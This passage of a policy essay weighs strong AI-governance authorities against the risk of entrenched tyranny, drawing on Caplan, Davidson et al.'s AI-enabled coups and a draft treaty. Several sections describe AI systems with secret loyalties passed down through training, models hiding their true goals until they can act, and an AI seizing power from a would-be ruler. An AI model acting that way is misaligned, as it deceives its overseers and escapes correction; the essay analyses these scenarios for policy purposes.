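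Fear of AI could help produce such a dictatorship. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes how governments afraid of terrorists with AI might introduce intense surveillance and let only a trusted minority use the most capable systems. It calls this a possible "overcorrection", because the minority could then use AI to make its rule permanent. Hendrycks's organization published the one-sentence statement on extinction that same year. So the critics of emergency power and at least some of the people they criticize agree on what could go wrong, but disagree about how likely it is and how much protection a strong authority would give in return.

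### Why a world state might never fall

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), explains how totalitarian rule could become permanent. Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly all of life to remake people, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. But the main ones did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

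He thinks it largely was. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China became milder because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but then it learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals, which may eventually overthrow it.

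A totalitarian world state would not face this choice, because its officials would have no better-run country to envy and no rival would overtake it if its economy stood still. On Caplan's account, watching ordinary citizens adds fairly little to a regime's lifespan, because the people who ended these regimes were inside the ruling party. His argument therefore counts more heavily against global governance than against preventive policing, the other of Bostrom's two main remedies for a vulnerable world.

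Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. He repeated the 5 percent figure in a 2008 Econlib post, where he warned that people who turn to world government for protection from global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for a greater threat.

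He admits that these numbers are guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with his view that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If the chance of that is better than even, and a world state would carry a 25 percent risk, the overall risk should be above 12.5 percent. He may have meant a looser union that leaves many countries independent, but then it is unclear which kind of union carries the 25 percent risk. An inspection treaty for AI would leave every member's government in place, so it is much closer to the 0.1 percent case.

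Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He doubts claims that humanity is doomed because few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. That record is useful evidence about problems such as poverty, his main example, but weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody would have survived to look back on a problem that killed everyone.

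### A coup without supporters

In 2008 Caplan doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to dominate the world, because he did not expect its monopoly to last long enough. By contrast, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect a company whose AI systems do its research to pull far ahead of its rivals, and they think a very small group could then seize power even in an established democracy.

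Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, hesitation among the soldiers helped to stop him. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
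- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If AI did most of the company's research, these systems could build the same loyalty into the next generation, and so on, until an army bought machines that secretly served someone else.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into the military's own robots.

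AI would also solve the succession problem that brought down Caplan's regimes. A ruler whose machines carry out orders and preserve the ruler's goals does not need a party through which a doubter could rise. Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely.

All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two routes also require armies or governments to depend on it. The study does not address how many leaders would want to seize power. Its evidence for secret loyalties is an experiment in which researchers built models that hid their true goals until they could act on them. The experiment shows that secret loyalties are possible, but it falls far short of showing that one could survive several generations of training and every test along the way.

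The study is most useful for judging proposals to combine all frontier AI development in one national project. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could end the race between companies, leave more room for safety work and protect models from theft. But nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the government would depend on a single supplier. They recommend avoiding such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

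In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions that a company's or a president's gain in power must meet to count as extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so self-reinforcing that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control over two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, which partly meets the first condition but not the other two.

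Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot", though by their own definition it was a distant one, since the company could sue and other agencies could keep using its models. Several changes together could bring about the third condition, which separates a bad government from a civilizational catastrophe. For example, strikes would lose their power if machines did the work, and AI systems that everyone depended on could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

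### Comparing the two risks

A government that is considering a strong authority over AI can compare the two dangers with a simple model. Let *c*₀ be the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction without the authority, and *c*₁ the chance with it. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the chances of entrenched rule without and with the authority. Finally, let *d* stand for how bad entrenched rule is compared with the catastrophe, so that *d* is 1 if they are equally bad. The expected loss is *c*₀ + *d* × *t*₀ without the authority and *c*₁ + *d* × *t*₁ with it. The authority is worthwhile only if:

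*c*₀ − *c*₁ > *d* × (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

The table applies this to two invented authorities that give the same protection but differ in how easily someone could abuse them.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of entrenched rule | Expected loss if *d* = 1 | Worthwhile if *d* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 5% | 1% | 6 | |
| Safer authority | 2% | 3% | 5 | below 1.5 |
| Riskier authority | 2% | 5% | 7 | below 0.75 |

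If entrenched rule is as bad as extinction, the safer authority is an improvement and the riskier one makes things worse. Someone who thinks entrenched rule is half as bad as extinction should accept even the riskier authority, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad should reject both.

People disagree widely about *d*. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he also notes that three quarters of Cambodians survived three years under the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate per head. Someone who counted only deaths among people alive today might therefore put *d* at about a quarter, but including the misery of every generation born under the regime would make it far higher. The value also depends on whether the regime is permanent, since survivors of a tyranny that falls after fifty years can rebuild.

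The probabilities are no more certain. Nobody has observed either outcome, and in this example a change of two percentage points in one estimate reverses the answer. Even whether *t* would rise or fall is uncertain. If Scher and colleagues are right that a treaty would keep superintelligence out of the hands of a few people, it could lower both risks, and would then be worthwhile at any value of *d*.

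The model also treats the two dangers as separate, although one can cause the other. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could no longer easily use other people to control it. If the AI secretly had other goals, it could then take power for itself. Caplan describes a different link. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An authority that became despotic might therefore protect people from catastrophe less well than its founders planned, though Stalin's rapid work on the atom bomb shows that such regimes can act forcefully against a danger they take seriously.

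The model leaves out ordinary costs, such as medicines that arrive late. It also compares an authority only with no authority, though a government could create one with tighter limits.

### Why the length of a power matters

A small yearly risk adds up the longer a power lasts. Suppose an emergency power carries a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone uses it to entrench their rule. The total chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, over 5 years and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 percent, over 50 years. This assumes the yearly chance stays the same, but it could rise as officials learn what the power can do, or fall as courts and journalists learn to watch them.

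Ending the power after five years also ends whatever protection it gave. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3 percent a year without the power and 0.1 percent with it, and the danger either continues for 50 years or disappears after 5. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe or entrenched rule within the 50 years.

| | Power lasts 50 years | Power ends after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Danger continues | 9.5% | 13.5% |
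| Danger disappears after 5 years | 5.4% | 1.0% |

An expiry date is a mistake in the first row's scenario and a large improvement in the second's. Lawmakers do not know in advance which scenario they face, so an expiry date is most useful if it requires them to find out before they vote again.

### Deciding when a power begins and ends

Legal limits would not stop a ruler who already commanded an obedient army of machines. But Davidson and colleagues think that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that limits can prevent such opportunities. They also argue that leaders have reason to agree on limits now, while they do not know who will be in a position to seize power.

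The first of these limits is a narrow trigger, which means the law names the event that allows officials to act, such as an AI agent attacking outside computers or a developer losing control of a copy of its model. A law that let officials act whenever AI endangered humanity would not limit them, because some such danger always exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden necessary. He wanted stronger measures only when there was evidence of imminent, concrete danger that was specific enough for lawmakers to write useful rules.

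Within ten months Amodei was asking for powers to block training runs, so his test evidently allows strong measures when someone thinks the evidence exists. But he was applying the test himself. A statute would have to specify who decides, and it would still not cover dangers its drafters had not imagined. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by letting officials investigate on weak evidence but shut something down only when an event named in the statute occurs.

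Sunset clauses, the second limit, work only if lawmakers sometimes refuse to renew the power. If a legislature renews a five-year power nine times out of ten, the power lasts 50 years on average. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder over time. A majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but later extensions need 60 percent, and none may last more than three months. However, 40 percent of the members could then end a protection that the country still needed.

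Lawmakers can soften this by letting only the harshest power expire. For example, an official's authority to close a data centre might end after two years, while companies' duty to report accidents continued. Naming a date in the clause also matters. Sanders's data-centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would end its moratorium only when a new law passed, so the moratorium would last indefinitely if Congress did nothing.

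### Checking the people who hold the power

Courts can decide whether the named event happened and whether a milder order would have been enough. Judges often defer to governments on security, as the Washington appeals court did in Anthropic's case, so the law should specify which questions they must examine and require officials to produce evidence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that government agencies increasingly rely on AI to write and carry out policy, while the standards for judicial review still assume that a human official can give reasons. If an agency used one AI system to decide that another was dangerous, the judge might have nobody to question about the decision.

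The fourth limit is to separate assessment from enforcement, so that the people who judge the danger don't gain power by calling it large. One body could test models and publish its estimate of the danger, and another could decide whether to issue an order. The independent verification organizations in Representative Obernolte's draft law might do the testing. The separation only works if the testers have their own budget and the enforcers can't dismiss them for an unwelcome answer.

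Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the separation of powers much more widely. They call certain advanced AI systems a fourth actor in society, the "Digital Gorilla" of their title, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They mean only that these systems make decisions with large consequences, not that they are conscious or legal persons. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They use the constitutional ideas of separated powers and federalism to derive a system in which many centres of authority check one another.

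The idea usefully draws attention to companies and AI systems as well as governments, but it assumes that AI is a separate actor. In the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, the AI is an extension of a president or a chief executive, so a constitution that counted AI as an independent check would have one fewer check than it appeared to. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that their mechanisms assume a liberal democracy, which limits their use in a treaty with China.

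Public reporting, the fifth limit, lets people outside the government notice abuse. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to disclose what their systems can do, who is using them and for what, how much computing power each use takes, and the rules the systems are trained to follow. Where publication would help an enemy or a criminal, the full information would go to a smaller group, including auditors and legislators from every major party. This would not fully solve the problem with the secret phone records programme, because an opposition politician who has seen secret evidence still can't explain it in public.

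### Inspections and authority between states

A country will resist inspections that expose its companies' methods or its military plans, so verification should reveal as little as possible beyond whether the country is obeying the rules. One simple tool is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's weights. Inspectors can record the fingerprint when training ends and calculate it again later. A different result shows that the model has changed, but the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about how the model works.

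Most of what inspectors need to know is harder to check. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. Inspectors looking for a secret loyalty would therefore need the kind of access that companies and armies most want to refuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the sensitive data and answer the inspectors' questions without revealing the rest. Both sides would then have to trust that system, which could itself have a secret loyalty.

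The last limit is to divide authority among states. Yoshua Bengio proposed a version of this in "AI and Catastrophic Risk", a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Under his proposal, a multilateral network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies would study safe AI and prepare defences against dangerous systems. Placing the laboratories under different governments is meant to prevent one person or country from capturing the whole effort. If one of those governments turned authoritarian, the other laboratories would still have comparable systems and people who understood them.

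Caplan's argument supports this arrangement, since free countries outside a bad regime eventually undermined it. But each additional laboratory is another place where someone could steal a dangerous model. The network would be safer if the laboratories shared their defensive work widely and kept the most dangerous systems in very few places, although countries without them would then depend on the countries that had them.

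### The limits in a bill and a treaty

The Sanders–Casar bill and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted are among the strongest measures proposed, so they most need limits. The table compares the two. The entries for the bill draw partly on the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published before introducing it.

| Limit | Sanders–Casar bill | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Clear for the pause, which has a training threshold; vague for "disempowerment of humanity" | Clear for training, which has numerical limits; broad for the ban on seeking superintelligence "by any means" |
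| Sunset clause | None for the ban, which is permanent; the pause ends when a department is ready | Halt ends when alignment research has succeeded; a member can leave after a year's notice |
| Court review | Courts try criminal cases and can normally review an agency's orders | Individuals would probably depend on their own country's courts |
| Separate assessment and enforcement | Weak: experts advise, but the department both judges and enforces | Partial: a technical body inspects and a council decides |
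| Public reporting | Absent from the summary | Members must explain publicly why they used force |
| Verification that reveals little | Absent from the summary, which has the department monitor systems throughout their lives | Weak for medium-sized training runs, where developers report code, data and plans |
| Authority shared among states | A goal for later negotiations | Partial: the United States and China decide together at first |

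A one-page summary leaves out much of a bill, so the lack of any mention of reporting proves little. But some features of the bill are clear enough to judge. The president can fire the head of a cabinet department at will, and the advisory board can only give recommendations. A president who wanted to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one would have considerable influence over which firms could build advanced AI. A separate testing agency whose director served a fixed term would make that influence harder to exert.

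The bill does address part of the danger of entrenched rule, since its definition of superintelligence covers systems able to overthrow the federal government. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would forbid any "person or entity" from building one. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so the ban should explicitly cover federal agencies and the armed forces. Otherwise, it might stop private companies but leave the government free to build a superintelligence alone. The sponsors could settle this when they reintroduce the bill.

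The treaty's veto for its two founders is a safeguard, because neither could turn the council against the other. But it could also make the halt hard to end. If raising the training limits takes both founders' votes, either founder alone could keep them in place, and the other could respond only by leaving the treaty.

The treaty's reach beyond its members is more worrying. The first article of Scher and colleagues' draft requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in countries that have not joined. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Scher and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a single failure anywhere could be fatal, and that follows from their view of the danger. But a country with no vote could lose access to advanced chips and face pressure from states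 that have them. The draft would be easier to defend if countries outside the council could challenge such measures before a body that neither founder controls.

### Can limited powers act in time?

The obvious objection to these limits is that an AI could do enormous damage before legal disputes are resolved. For example, a swarm of agents could spread through computer networks in hours.

Most of the limits need not delay the first action. American surveillance law lets the attorney general begin some emergency surveillance without a court order, provided that the government applies for one within seven days. Under a similar AI law, an official could disconnect a data centre as soon as an event named in the law occurred, and the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. A sunset clause and a public report would also take effect after the emergency starts, while a separate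 assessment body would decide beforehand which warning signs to look for.

The Hugging Face breach suggests that courts are not usually the slowest part of the response. OpenAI had an alert about two weeks before the attack, but the government did not know anything was wrong, so even unlimited powers would not have helped it act sooner. Requiring companies to report such alerts would have saved more time than letting the government act without a judge's approval.

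Officials should need prior approval for actions they can't undo. If they disconnect a data centre and turn out to be wrong, they can reconnect it within hours, though the interruption may have harmed hospitals or banks that relied on it. Destroying the only copies of a model is permanent, and a missile strike on another country's computers could start a war. Some delay is worth accepting in those cases, even though it will occasionally let a real danger grow.

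The two-risk model can show how much delay is worth accepting. The riskier authority in the earlier example lowered the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent but raised the chance of entrenched rule to 5 percent, for a total of 7 when *d* is 1, compared with 6 for no authority. Suppose limits on this authority slow it down, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 2.5 percent, but also cut the chance of entrenched rule to 2 percent. The total falls to 4.5, so the limited authority is better than no authority.

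These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the answer would change if the danger moved so fast that even a short delay removed most of the protection. Shared authority between states is the limit most likely to cause that much delay, because two rival governments may need days to agree. They could decide in advance which actions each may take alone, such as disconnecting computers on its own territory, and require a joint decision only for action across a border.
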